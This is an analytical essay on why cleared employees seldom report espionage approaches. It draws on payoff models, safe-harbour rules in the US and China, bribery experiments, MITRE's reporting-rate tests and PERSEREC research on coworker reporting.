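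Suppose the bribe is worth 10, the target has no scruples, the chance of being caught is 10 percent and the punishment is 200. Accepting then leaves the target 10 worse off on average. Refusing costs 1 if the target reports the offer, but only 0.4 if the target stays silent and there are no tests, so the target refuses and stays silent. If the legislature doubles the punishment, accepting leaves the target 30 worse off, but the costs of silence and reporting don't change. Neither the chance of being caught (q) nor the punishment (F) appears in the reporting condition, so longer sentences for espionage can reduce the number of spies without increasing the number of reports. The agency doesn't learn of the offer, and the recruiter moves on to another target.

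Tests affect both whether a target accepts an approach and whether the target reports it. If 5 percent of approaches are tests, the chance of being caught after accepting rises from 10 to 14.5 percent.

The bribe also does not have to be money. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, a study for a Defense Department research centre, Herbig (2017) examined 67 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1990. Money was a motive for 28 percent and divided loyalties for 22 percent, and 68 percent received no payment. Some of the unpaid may have been hoping for money, since the authorities stopped a quarter of the group before they passed anything on. But someone who wants to help a foreign country may feel no discomfort and would accept without payment. Such a person has no wish to report the approach, however easy the agency makes reporting.

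### After the first unreported favour

Once a target has taken an undeclared fee, reporting also means confessing. Suppose the fee and the delay together add a penalty of 5. A target who confesses is certain to receive it, while one who keeps quiet receives it only if the agency finds out. With the share of tests still at 5 percent, the chance of discovery is 0.069. The table shows how much of the added penalty the agency would have to waive for the target to report.

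| Target's position | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee taken | 1 | 1.38 | Report |
| One fee taken, no leniency | 6 | 1.73 | Stay silent |
| One fee taken, half the extra penalty waived | 3.5 | 1.73 | Stay silent |
| One fee taken, nine-tenths waived | 1.5 | 1.73 | Report |

So the tests that persuade an uncompromised employee to report don't persuade one who has already taken a fee, and neither does a modest discount on the penalty. Even waiving nine-tenths of the penalty stops working if the target waits too long, because each new favour adds to it. Once the total passes about 12, the target again does better by staying silent.

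A recruiter can use threats to strengthen their control over a target. The Global Times newspaper article *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage* (2024) relays an example from China's Ministry of State Security. Foreign agents detained a Chinese scholar named Li on a research trip, threatened him with life imprisonment and made him sign a cooperation agreement and hand over internal research. They then threatened to report him to the Chinese authorities unless he kept supplying information from home.

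Such a threat may be a bluff, because a recruiter who carries it out loses a source, but few people in Li's position would want to take that risk. The threat no longer works once the target has confessed and their own government has forgiven the offence.

### Safe harbours in American and Chinese rules

A safe harbour promises no punishment, or less, to people who come forward in time. American clearance rules contain a weak version. Under SEAD 4, an official reviewing a current clearance holder should consider whether the person reported the problem voluntarily and answered questions truthfully and completely. It counts in people's favour if they complied promptly with the rules on reporting foreign contacts, requests or threats, or made a prompt, good-faith effort to correct an omission "before being confronted with the facts". An official who still has concerns can let someone keep the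 clearance with a warning.

SEAD 4 gives the employee little to rely on, however. It lists these points only as factors to weigh. As in Executive Order 12968, doubts go against the employee, who gains no enforceable right. SEAD 4 also covers only clearances and sensitive posts, so an analyst who confesses to selling a document could gain favor with the clearance official and still face prosecution. A failure to report counts against the employee, as does any concealment that a foreign service could exploit. SEAD 4 therefore gives an employee who has kept quiet for a year reasons both to come forward and to stay silent.

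China's rules go further because they cover criminal liability. Article 55 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) allows a lighter punishment or none for a spy who surrenders voluntarily, and requires a reward for significant meritorious service. A second clause applies to people whom a hostile organisation coerced or induced into joining it abroad. They may escape liability if they show repentance and confess in time, either at a Chinese mission abroad or, once home, to state security or through their employer. Li confessed on his return, and the ministry says the authorities absolved him and protected him in his later work.

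Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026) gives the ministry's account of a more recent case, involving a researcher named Zhang who had worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China. While Zhang was a postdoctoral researcher abroad, a man named Bu, who claimed to work for an investment consultancy, won him over with dinners, gifts and trips, and hired him as a paid adviser under a consulting contract. Bu first asked about academic topics, then about Zhang's earlier research. Zhang disclosed some internal information, partly out of friendship and partly because he had signed the contract.

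Back in China, Zhang joined a defence institute. When Bu and an associate asked about core components of a piece of equipment, he became suspicious and changed the subject. Instead of reporting them, he tried to end the relationship by being uncooperative, and eventually they gave up. He told his employer only later, at a routine one-to-one meeting.

The ministry says it spared Zhang because he had reported voluntarily, had not known who the men were while he was abroad, had cut off contact once he noticed suspicious signs, and had done no serious harm. The routine meeting may have mattered as much as the prospect of leniency. It made reporting easier because Zhang did not have to find the right office or explain why he had asked for an appointment.

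These two cases are limited evidence because both accounts come from a security ministry that wants people to confess and has good reason to publicise cases that ended well. They do not show how many people confessed and went to prison anyway, and the word "may" in Article 55 leaves the authorities free to refuse leniency.

### What experiments on bribery suggest

Economists have studied a similar problem in bribery, where both sides normally have reason to keep quiet. One proposal, known as asymmetric penalties, is to punish only the official who takes a bribe, not the person who paid it.

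*Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with 360 students in Hyderabad, India. Half played officials, who could demand up to 200 rupees for a service that a citizen was already entitled to. The citizen could refuse at great cost, pay quietly, or pay and report. A bribe paid quietly had a 5 percent chance of being detected, and reporting raised that to 40 percent. In one version of the game, both sides paid a fine if caught. In another, only the official paid a fine, and the citizen got the bribe back.

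When citizens had immunity, the share of decisions to pay and report rose from 25 to 59 percent, and the share to pay without reporting fell from 58 to 19 percent. The share of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 38 to 24 percent, but that is a difference of only six people in groups of 45 and weak evidence on its own (p = 0.08). Reporting fell to about its original level when the experimenters let officials retaliate after an unsuccessful prosecution and also stopped refunding the bribe. An employee who expects trouble at work after reporting is in much the same position as the citizens in that version of the experiment.

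Citizens chose to report in a quarter of decisions even when both sides faced a fine and reporting lost the citizen money on average, which suggests that conscience or anger can partly substitute for a reward. They were also more likely to report large demands and to pay small ones quietly. A recruiter's first small fee may likewise seem too trivial to report.

But the citizens in the experiment were victims of extortion. Li's position was similar, but an analyst who is pleased with $1,000 for a short paper is closer to what economists call collusive bribery, in which both sides gain. Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016), in *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery*, suspected that immunity for the briber would not work in such cases, because it could help the briber enforce the deal, and they tested this in Bonn and Shanghai. An earlier version of the study, *Symmetric vs.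 Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Bribery*, found that bribers reported more often under asymmetric penalties than under equal ones, but that recipients were also more likely to grant the corrupt favour, so more reports can come with more corruption.

Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, explain how this can happen. In their model, an entrepreneur pays a bribe first, and the bureaucrat can keep the money and do nothing. The entrepreneur cannot sue, and a threat to report is not believable if reporting brings the full fine. Partial leniency makes the threat believable if the reduced fine is no higher than the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a fine of 100, the reduced fine would have to be 10 or less. Both sides can then keep evidence of the deal as security against cheating, which makes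 possible a one-off bribe that neither would otherwise have risked.

This danger is probably smaller in espionage. A foreign officer working from abroad is beyond the reach of the target's courts, and can threaten to expose the target whether or not the law offers leniency. A safe harbour for the target weakens that threat. But it could cause the problem Buccirossi and Spagnolo describe if the recruiter lived in the target's country without diplomatic immunity, because the target could then threaten to confess unless the recruiter paid.

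The bribery research also suggests that leniency should depend on reporting. *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a model and prosecution data to study a Chinese reform of 1997, and concluded that leniency for both givers and takers of bribes can weaken the incentive to report. In *Legalizing Bribe Giving*, Dufwenberg and Spagnolo recommend giving immunity only to people who report. A safe harbour for officials should have the same condition, because protecting everybody who took a consulting fee would remove their reason to report it.

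### Late and tactical confession

A dependable safe harbour could also encourage people to take the money first and confess later. In the earlier example, a bribe worth 10 was not worth taking because the expected punishment was 20. Suppose six in ten of the spies who would otherwise be caught sense the danger, confess in time and go free. The expected punishment then falls to 8, and the bribe becomes worth taking.

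Hoffman may have tried something like this. On 31 October 2012, after the last of his three deliveries, he walked into the FBI's office in Norfolk and reported that Russian intelligence had recruited him. He said he had kept up the contact to set a trap for Vladimir. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *US v. Robert Patrick Hoffman, II* (2015), the government's explanation was that he suspected he was under surveillance. FBI agents told him to notify them of any further contact, but on 17 and 18 November he went back to the site in the park without telling them. The jury rejected his story in 90 minutes, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence.

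Rule-makers can make the tactic less attractive. The United States requires people to come forward before officials confront them, which excludes the latest confessions but does not stop someone who notices the surveillance in time. China also confiscates whatever a spy and the spy's relatives received. Confiscation makes little difference in the example, because most people who take the bribe are never caught and never need to confess. Rule-makers could do better by reserving full immunity for people who did not know whom they were dealing with or who acted under threat, as Zhang and Li did according to the ministry. Someone who knowingly sold secrets would get at best a reduced sentence.

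Under that limit, an official who has knowingly sold secrets for two years has the least reason to come forward, even though he has more to tell investigators than one who wrote a single harmless paper. Hoffman's case may discourage such people further, because a frightened source could easily remember that Hoffman went to the FBI and forget what Hoffman had done before and afterwards. A government could reasonably offer full protection for early reports and a smaller but definite reduction in punishment for late reports that are complete and truthful.

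### Offers to several members of a group

A target's best choice sometimes also depends on what colleagues do. Suppose three people share a secret that is valuable only while all of them keep it. If all three hold out, each gets 10. If anyone defects, each defector gets the recruiter's bribe of 1 and the others get 0. A member who expects the other two to hold out refuses the bribe, because 10 is more than 1. A member who expects someone else to defect accepts it, because 1 is more than 0.

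Economists first analysed offers of this kind in business. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, in *Naked Exclusion* (1991), argued that a monopolist can get customers to sign exclusive contracts cheaply if each expects enough of the others to sign to keep a rival out of the market. Segal and Whinston, in a comment on that paper in 2000, showed that the monopolist doesn't need customers to expect this if it can divide and conquer by making better offers to some than to others. In the example, the recruiter offers the first member slightly more than 10, which is enough to win her over whatever the others do. Once the other two know this, each will settle for 1. The recruiter pays about 12 in total, instead of the 30 it would cost to compensate all three in full.

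The recruiter can pay even less by making each payment depend on what the others do, as Dal Bó showed for committees in *Bribing Voters* (2007). The recruiter promises each member 11 if that member is the only defector, and 1 if someone else defects too. Each member then does better by defecting, whether or not anyone else does, so all three defect and the recruiter pays only 3 in total.

Telling colleagues about an offer does not help against this last method, because each member would still earn more by defecting even if they knew about all three offers. Only an outside authority can change the result, by blocking the payments, punishing those who accept or rewarding those who refuse. Disclosure can even help a recruiter who uses divide and conquer, since the other two will accept less once they learn that the first has defected.

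Disclosure does help against the simple bribe of 1, where the problem is mistrust. Suppose a member believes that the recruiter has approached both colleagues and that each has a 30 percent chance of holding out. The chance that both do is 9 percent, so holding out is worth 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, and the member accepts the bribe. Then one colleague openly reports her offer. The member now puts that colleague's chance of holding out at 95 percent, because someone planning to accept would be unlikely to report the offer. Holding out is then worth 0.95 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.85, and the member refuses.

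Hearing only about the offers can have the opposite effect. In a group of eleven with the same payoffs, suppose that people always hold out if nobody approaches them and have a 30 percent chance of holding out if somebody does. A member who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the recruiter has approached any given colleague values holding out at about 2.2, and refuses the bribe. If a security bulletin raises that estimate to 30 percent, the value falls to about 0.95, and the member accepts. An agency that warns staff about a wave of approaches would therefore do better to include how many people have reported and refused.

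## How often people report an approach when it is tested

An agency can tell staff how many people have reported only if it has measured this, and few organisations have. Reports are easy to count, but people who receive an approach and tell nobody leave no record. The reporting rate is the share of people who report among those who received something reportable, so whoever calculates it has to know every recipient. They can know this if they sent the messages themselves, or if a real recruiter used a mail system they can search.

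Most of the published figures come from MITRE, a non-profit company that runs six research centres for the US government and has more than 9,500 employees.

### Three LinkedIn messages to 300 people

In 2020 MITRE's behavioural psychologists posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and wrote to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, each employee received three LinkedIn messages based on ones that foreign adversaries had sent, and each message went clearly further than the last. Afterwards the psychologists asked people who had reported the messages, and people who had not, to attend a one-hour security interview and fill in a 109-item questionnaire.

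MITRE gives the reporting rate as "no more than 39%" on that page. But Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff (2024) give it as 35 percent in *Employee Risk Recognition and Reporting of Malicious Elicitations*, although Caputo and Danley had also worked on the 2020 experiment. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2025), a bulletin on insider threats, repeats the 35 percent figure.

None of the three documents explains the difference, which amounts to 12 people out of 300. The two figures may have different denominators. If 105 people reported, they would be 35 percent of all 300, but 39 percent of the 270 left after excluding about 30 who may never have opened the messages. The words "no more than" may also mean that 39 percent includes some doubtful cases. The choice between the two figures matters little in practice, because a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about five points either way.

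By either figure, most of the people who received three increasingly blatant messages did not tell their employer. The 300 had not volunteered for a security study, so their behaviour was probably closer to ordinary behaviour than volunteers' would be. The setting is also still realistic, since the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 covered networking sites as well as job platforms (Cluley 2026, *Got a LinkedIn message from a recruiter?*).

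MITRE used the interviews to check the usual explanations for not reporting, such as awkward reporting channels, doubts about anonymity, fear of retaliation and low expectations of what security staff would do. It found statistical differences in attitude between people who reported and people who did not, but did not say in its public summary which were largest. Some of the answers may also have been excuses, because it is uncomfortable to explain in a security interview why you did not report a foreign recruiter.

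### One email to 57 experts

A real campaign produced a much lower figure. In March 2022, someone from a self-described "consulting company that integrates the world's top talents" sent the same email to 57 MITRE employees over 15 days. The sender was recruiting for a foreign talent programme, which a government uses to attract experts from abroad. Massey (2023), a MITRE security director, described the campaign to a National Academies roundtable.

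The sender had chosen the 57 recipients carefully. Fifty held a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Fifty-five were mid-career or senior staff, and the two junior recipients were both rising experts in AI. At least 25 specialized in AI and two in quantum computing.

Three of the 57 (5 percent) reported the email to MITRE's security staff, so at least 47 clearance holders did not. Some of those who did not report it said they had deleted or ignored the email, and others said they had never seen it. The three who reported it said they found the message and its sender obviously suspicious.

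Massey calls the result far below expectations. With only three reports, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 15 percent, but even 15 percent is well below 35 percent.

Part of the gap exists because the employees in the 2020 experiment had three messages to report, not one. If each message had an equal and independent chance of prompting a report, a total of 35 percent would mean about 13 percent per message. The later LinkedIn messages were also blatant, while the 2022 email was a single unsolicited offer of the kind experts often receive.

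The 5 percent is better read as a measure of how many people volunteer information that a security office would like to have. The other 95 percent did not necessarily break a rule, because SEAD 3 exempts limited or casual contact, and someone who deletes one email from a stranger has barely had any contact.

After the campaign, MITRE ran an awareness drive, and reports of suspicious emails rose by 39 percent. This figure measures growth in the number of reports, unlike the 39 percent in the LinkedIn experiment. If the share of recipients who report grew by the same proportion, it would rise from 5 percent to about 7 percent. There was no comparison group, so the increase may partly reflect an unusual number of suspicious emails.

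### Practice against slides

Caputo and her colleagues then tested whether better training could raise the rate. They recruited 72 MITRE employees for a "Secure and Savvy Professional Networking Training Study" and randomly split them into two groups of 36. One group read slides covering MITRE's annual security training and the warning signs of elicitation, such as urgency, flattery and offers that are too good to be true.

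The other group read the same slides and then practised for about five weeks. The researchers sent each participant four malicious emails, four harmless ones and, if they had the participant's mobile number, one malicious text message. They periodically told participants which messages they had handled correctly and pointed out the warning signs in the malicious ones.

Both groups then heard that the study was over. Two weeks later the researchers began testing them, sending 12 malicious messages and 5 harmless ones over the next 12 months. They had set up nine web domains and four Gmail accounts to hide the connection with MITRE, and one sender posed as a student at a nearby university. A separate panel of 41 employees had rated the messages beforehand, and the researchers dropped any malicious message that the panel had found ambiguous. One of the harmless messages was an invitation to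 join ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. MITRE's security office told the researchers which employees had reported which messages.

| Average per participant | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages reported | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmless messages reported (false alarms) | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Malicious messages answered | 3.9% | 1.3% |

Practice raised the reporting of malicious messages by almost 24 percentage points. Each group had only 36 people, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 12 and 35 points. The estimated gain was 19 points after adjusting for clearance, gender, length of service and earlier reporting. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over the year.

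This is a large effect for a small amount of effort. MITRE's *Evaluating Skills-Based Training for Employee Risk Recognition and Reporting of Malicious Elicitations* (2025) describes the practice as reading nine messages and reporting four of them, in addition to a standard 30-minute course. The researchers did most of the work, since they had to send each participant's feedback by hand. Caputo and colleagues think software could do much of this.

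The replies show that people who didn't report a message were rarely interested in it. People in the slides-only group failed to report 69 percent of the malicious messages but answered only about 4 percent. Most of them acted like a loyal person who turns down a recruiter but doesn't report the approach.

### More reports or better judgement?

Practice also doubled the rate of false alarms, so part of its effect was to make people report more of everything. Caputo and colleagues argue that it improved their judgement as well. Their evidence is a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which expresses how well someone separates a signal from noise:

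d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of malicious messages that a person reports, FA is the share of harmless messages they report, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who reports both kinds equally often should score 0. The average score was 1.39 with practice and 1.02 with slides only.

Their calculation is flawed, however. Because they had sent more malicious messages than harmless ones, they first multiplied H by 0.706 and FA by 0.294, the shares of malicious and harmless messages among the 17. With those weights, a person who reports half of each kind at random scores 0.67 instead of 0. Putting the group averages from the table into the ordinary formula gives about 1.03 for practice and 0.88 for slides. This is only a rough check, because an average of individual scores can differ from a score based on averages. It suggests that practice made people much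 more willing to report but only slightly better at choosing what to report.

An agency might still be happy with that. The researchers call a false alarm the least harmful error an employee can make, though it creates extra work, mainly for the office that reads the reports. In the trial, malicious messages outnumbered harmless ones by 12 to 5. Harmless messages are far more common in an ordinary inbox, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of reports there. False alarms also became more frequent in both groups over the year.

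### Who reported more

Holding a clearance made no clear difference to reporting, but the trial, with 72 people, was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. People who had reported more often in the eight months before the study tended to report more during it, which suggests that reporting is partly a habit.

The longer staff had worked at MITRE, the smaller the share of malicious messages they reported. The difference was about 0.8 points per year, so a person with 20 years' service would report about 15 points less than a newcomer. The researchers do not explain why. Perhaps people who have deleted hundreds of odd emails without consequence see no reason to report the next one. This pattern is a problem for MITRE because the recruiter in March 2022 wrote almost entirely to mid-career and senior staff.

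### How far the trial can be trusted

Everyone in the trial was a volunteer, and the recruitment notices were aimed particularly at active networkers and people with public-facing jobs. People who sign up for a security course are probably more likely to report than colleagues who ignored the notice. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it doesn't make either group typical of the company's staff. The slides-only group reported 31 percent of malicious messages, at the same company where 5 percent had reported the real email in 2022. The difference in messages explains some of that gap, and self-selection may explain some of the rest.

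It is also unclear what participants learned from the practice. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the practice group may simply have spent more time reading and thinking about elicitation, and they suggest having a future control group read the same messages for the same length of time.

Another explanation is that the practice group learned that MITRE sends fake recruiters to its own staff. During the practice weeks, when participants knew to expect fakes, they reported 69 percent of the malicious messages and 33 percent of the harmless ones. They reported less once they believed the study had ended, but after five weeks of spotting fakes, some may have suspected that the next odd message was another test. If so, an employer could get part of the benefit much more cheaply by announcing that it runs tests.

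A technical error made the results slightly less clear: MITRE's own security filter blocked the third malicious message to the practice group. Excluding that message lowers both averages, to 49.8 percent with practice and 28.5 percent without, but hardly changes the gap.

The researchers work for MITRE, tested their own colleagues and are arranging to license the course to training companies. These facts make an independent replication more valuable, though they don't justify dismissing a randomised trial with published methods. Good places to run one would be a government agency, a university and a company with no defence work.

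No such repeat seems to have been published. MITRE's *Media & Publications*, which runs to 2026, lists no new version of either experiment. It lists a 2024 talk on how academics recognise and report risks, but no paper from that study. MITRE (2026) still advertises methods for improving reports of foreign recruitment, but gives no new reporting rates. The current projects listed in MITRE's *About Us* are on other subjects. The team says it keeps most of its research unpublished, partly to avoid helping adversaries, so government sponsors may have better figures than the public.

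### What a low rate means for a campaign

A reporting rate of 5 percent sounds useless, but a recruiter who writes to many people needs every one of them to stay quiet. Suppose each of n targets reports with probability r, and each decides independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 5 percent and 57 targets, this is 1 − 0.95^57, or about 95 percent. The table applies the formula to the rates MITRE measured.

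| Reporting rate | 1 target | 5 targets | 20 targets | 57 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (real email, 2022) | 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 31% (slides only) | 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 35% (LinkedIn experiment) | 35% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 54.7% (slides and practice) | 55% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

A large, uniform campaign is therefore likely to be discovered even among people who rarely report. If every target received the same email from the same sender, one report also lets security staff search the company's mail system for the other copies and speak to the recipients who didn't report it. Better training helps most when a recruiter has only a few targets. It adds little against a large campaign, where at least one report is nearly certain anyway.

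The formula depends heavily on the assumption that each person's chance of reporting is independent of the others'. All 57 people at MITRE read the same text, so a more convincing text would have been more convincing to all of them. Suppose half of all campaigns are so plausible that nobody reports them, and the other half prompt 10 percent of targets to report. The average rate is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one report from 57 people falls to about 50 percent, because half of the campaigns produce no reports however many people the recruiter contacts.

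Colleagues can also influence whether the others report. If two recipients discuss an odd email, one may persuade the other to report it, or each may assume that the other will.

Differences between people are less of a problem. If three of 57 employees report every approach and the other 54 report none, the average is again about 5 percent, and a recruiter who writes to all of them is certain to reach someone who reports. But a recruiter who can tell which employees report will avoid those three.

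A single report from a group of 57 may also come too late. The formula gives the chance that somebody reports at some point, and in a 15-day campaign another target could have accepted in the first week, before anyone reported.

### One target at a time

Recruiters can avoid most of this risk by approaching fewer people. A recruiter who spends a year cultivating one engineer needs only that engineer to stay silent. At a reporting rate of 35 percent, the agency has a 65 percent chance of receiving no report.

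Even 35 percent is probably too high for such a case. The LinkedIn experiment made its recruiter's approach increasingly obvious, and the training trial used only malicious messages that a panel had found unambiguous. A good recruiter instead adapts each message to what the target already expects to receive. No published experiment has measured how many people report a patient, personal approach in which nothing looks wrong for months.

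A recruiter could also approach ten people separately with ten different stories. If each person has a 35 percent chance of reporting, the formula still gives a 99 percent chance of at least one report, but that report may not reveal the other approaches. If one engineer reports a consultant's offer, the agency can't connect it to the supposed headhunter writing to her colleague unless the two approaches share a detail such as an email address or payment account.

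An employer's ability to detect an approach also depends on the channel used. Massey quotes a 2018 contract in which a Chinese talent programme asked organisations to invite candidates to interviews by telephone or fax instead of email, and to keep the programme's name out of written notices. An employer can search its own mail server but has no access to phone calls or private LinkedIn accounts, so the target's report may be the only evidence it ever gets of approaches made that way.

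Better training is therefore most valuable against careful recruiters, who are also the hardest to test against. If practice raised the reporting rate for a single tailored approach from 31 to 55 percent, the recruiter's chance of going unreported would fall from 69 to 45 percent. It is unknown whether practice can do this, because people in the trial learned to look for signs that a careful recruiter would leave out.

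### Testing people without telling them

Both of MITRE's experiments relied on deception. In the training trial, participants signed a consent form and MITRE's ethics board approved the study, but the researchers told participants it had finished when a year of testing remained. In the LinkedIn experiment, the researchers picked people at random instead of asking for volunteers.

Such tests have also caused a dispute at Stony Brook University in New York State. A physicist there received test approaches from researchers, told his department chair about them and objected to the exercise.

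His response also shows how a study can undercount reports. For many academics, the department chair is the natural person to tell about a strange offer, and the chair can pass the news on. But a study that counts only reports to a security office would record a scientist who told his chair as silent. The training trial counted reports that reached MITRE's security office, which makes sense in a company where everyone has been told where to report. In a university, the same method could make staff look less careful than they are.

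There are good reasons to object to such tests on a campus. Clearance holders accept a duty to report when they take the job, but most academics have not, and their work depends on answering strangers. A fake offer takes up their time, may worry them, and gives them a reason to distrust the next genuine invitation from abroad. Scientists born overseas may also wonder whether they were tested because of their origins, particularly after the China Initiative prosecutions.

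Researchers argue that no other method can measure how often people report an approach. According to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Caputo told a workshop that passive data on whether research security measures work do not exist, and that researchers still need to collect data actively. She was speaking about research security in general, but the point is especially strong for recruitment approaches. Most people would probably say in a survey that they would report one, but most people in the LinkedIn experiment did not. Warning people about a particular test would also change how they respond to it.

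Universities already run a milder version of such tests. Stony Brook University told its whole campus in a 2022 notice, *SBU Security Training and Awareness Working Group*, that it periodically sends emails modelled on real phishing attacks, which are fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or install harmful software. Staff and students therefore know that tests happen, but not when. The university also said that only a small group responsible for security training sees the results, and that it was changing the programme in response to comments from the campus.

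Such an announcement answers much of the objection to testing people secretly. It would spoil an experiment on how people behave when they expect no test, but not a programme meant to raise reporting. A reasonable compromise would be to run one unannounced test with an ethics board's approval, publish the overall reporting rate without naming anyone, and then announce a permanent programme. The people in the unannounced test should be told about it soon afterwards, and telling a manager should count as a report.

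## Why colleagues seldom report each other

Clearance holders must also report worrying conduct by colleagues. This duty is harder to test than the duty to report an approach. Researchers can send 300 people a fake job offer, but to see who reports a colleague they would have to plant a convincing fake spy in each of many offices. The evidence therefore comes from personnel files, interviews and surveys. Most of it is the work of the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon unit that studies how to vet and monitor people in trusted jobs.

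The fullest study, Wood and Marshall-Mies's *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), is more than twenty years old. It drew on interviews with 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies, six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 coworkers, and earlier research. The managers said that most reports were self-reports, a few came from supervisors and very few came from coworkers. This was only their impression, because none of the agencies kept data on who reported what.

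### Who supplies the damaging information

Personnel files give firmer numbers. In *Sources of Information and Issues Leading to Clearance Revocations*, Fischer and Morgan (2002) examined 864 Defense Department clearance revocations from fiscal year 1998 and recorded the source of each piece of damaging information.

| Source of the information | Enlisted | Officers | Civilian staff | Contractors |
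|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clearance holder | 16% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Supervisors | 13% | 13% | 4% | 5% |
| Police reports | 8% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Coworkers | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

The top row makes people look more willing to report themselves than they were. Most of that information came from interviews in which clearance holders were answering an investigator's questions rather than choosing to report.

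Coworkers seldom provide relevant information even when an investigator asks them directly. Wood and Marshall-Mies cite a 2001 review of 4,721 routine periodic reinvestigations of clearance holders at four agencies. Interviews with coworkers produced relevant information in 1 to 3 percent of the cases that included them, and interviews with supervisors in 2 to 5 percent. Interviews with former spouses did so in 16 to 29 percent, though investigators seldom conducted them.

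These figures don't show how often coworkers report what they see, because nobody knows how many had seen something reportable. According to PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, most of the reinvestigations found no relevant information from any source, and fewer than 5 percent led the agency to act. The statistics don't distinguish coworkers who had nothing to report from those who were covering for a friend.

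The revocation cases are better evidence because in each one there was something to find. But the damaging information was mostly about drug use, crime, alcohol and debt, and hardly ever about loyalty to the United States. Coworkers may not have known about a weekend arrest or an unpaid loan. The files therefore show that coworkers supply very little information about each other's private troubles, but they are much weaker evidence of what coworkers would do if they saw someone copying secret documents.

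### Serious misconduct gets reported more often

In 1992, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees fair treatment in the federal civil service, asked 13,432 federal employees what wrongdoing they had seen at work in the past year and whether they had told anyone who could act on it. Wood and Marshall-Mies use four of the survey's items as a rough stand-in for security reporting.

| What the employee saw | Number who saw it | Share who reported it |
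|---|---|---|
| Abusing a government post for private gain | 281 | 35% |
| Stealing government property | 140 | 37% |
| Stealing government money | 47 | 53% |
| Taking bribes or kickbacks | 23 | 78% |

The last figure comes from only 18 people, so the true share could plausibly be between about 56 and 93 percent. The pattern is still informative, because reporting roughly doubles from the mildest offence to the worst. Even the lowest rate is about the same as the share of employees who reported the fake recruiter in MITRE's LinkedIn experiment, so people do not always report colleagues less often than strangers.

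However, the survey probably makes respondents seem more willing to report than they are. They described their own behaviour, and someone who looked away from a theft may not have counted it as one they saw. Those who did report mostly told their own supervisor or someone more senior, which is easier than going to a security office.

The focus groups made the same distinction between serious and minor matters. One supervisor said that if there were a real threat, "there is no one in this room who wouldn't report to Security". Security staff had helped choose whom to invite, so the participants may have been more conscientious than most. In a separate poll of the general public, four-fifths of respondents said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, but about half of those would first ask the coworker to stop, which is a decent way to treat a careless colleague but would warn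 a spy.

### What supervisors knew about past spies

In 1985 the Stilwell Commission, which reviewed security in the Defense Department, found that virtually every recent espionage case involved "evidence of conduct known to the commander or supervisor" that might have affected the spy's access if someone had recognised and reported it. Jonathan Pollard was arrested after a coworker reported him, but Jerry Whitworth's colleagues did not report seeing him copy a sensitive communications line.

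The commission studied known spies in hindsight, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Suppose that 20 of a million clearance holders are spies, and that 90 percent of the spies and 5 percent of everyone else drink heavily or have money trouble. If coworkers reported every case, the agency would receive about 50,000 reports, of which 18, or about one in 2,800, would concern spies.

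Now suppose coworkers report only people who take classified papers home without permission. If half of the spies and one in a thousand of the others do this visibly, the agency gets about 1,010 reports, 10 of which concern spies. It misses eight spies whom the broader duty would nominally have brought to its attention, but it has a far better chance of investigating each report properly. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on private troubles being common and the removal of secrets being rare.

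### Why people say nothing

Employees who had never seen such a calculation reasoned in much the same way. The Defense Department's rules at the time listed 13 areas of concern, including allegiance to the United States, sexual behaviour, alcohol and emotional disorders. Coworkers in the focus groups ranked security violations first, then problems that could expose someone to blackmail, such as gambling, and finally what one of them called "the more private things". Many could not see what a colleague's drinking had to do with espionage. A supervisor guessed that a hundred alcohol or mental health cases went unreported for every one that was reported.

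The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, who reviewed the research for PERSEREC in 2001, thought they had a point. The duty to report such things assumes that bad behaviour reveals a flawed character, which makes someone more likely to spy. Sarbin argued that studies since the 1920s had repeatedly contradicted this by finding that people who behave badly in one situation often behave well in another.

The vague wording of the rules also discouraged reporting. The department first gave coworkers a reporting duty in 1987, in a brief paragraph about information with "potentially serious security significance". To follow it, an employee has to guess what a security specialist would consider significant. Some participants did not know that their workplace had a security manager, and others disagreed about whether to go to that person or to their own boss.

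Loyalty would keep many people quiet even under clearer rules. One manager told the researchers, "Big Brother is not the American way." Sarbin thought that people learn the rule against snitching so early that an appeal to national security will rarely overcome it. Robert Giacalone, who wrote a parallel review, found that people are also less likely to report someone they depend on. This is a problem for a security office, because the people who know an analyst's habits best usually need the analyst's help to finish their own work.

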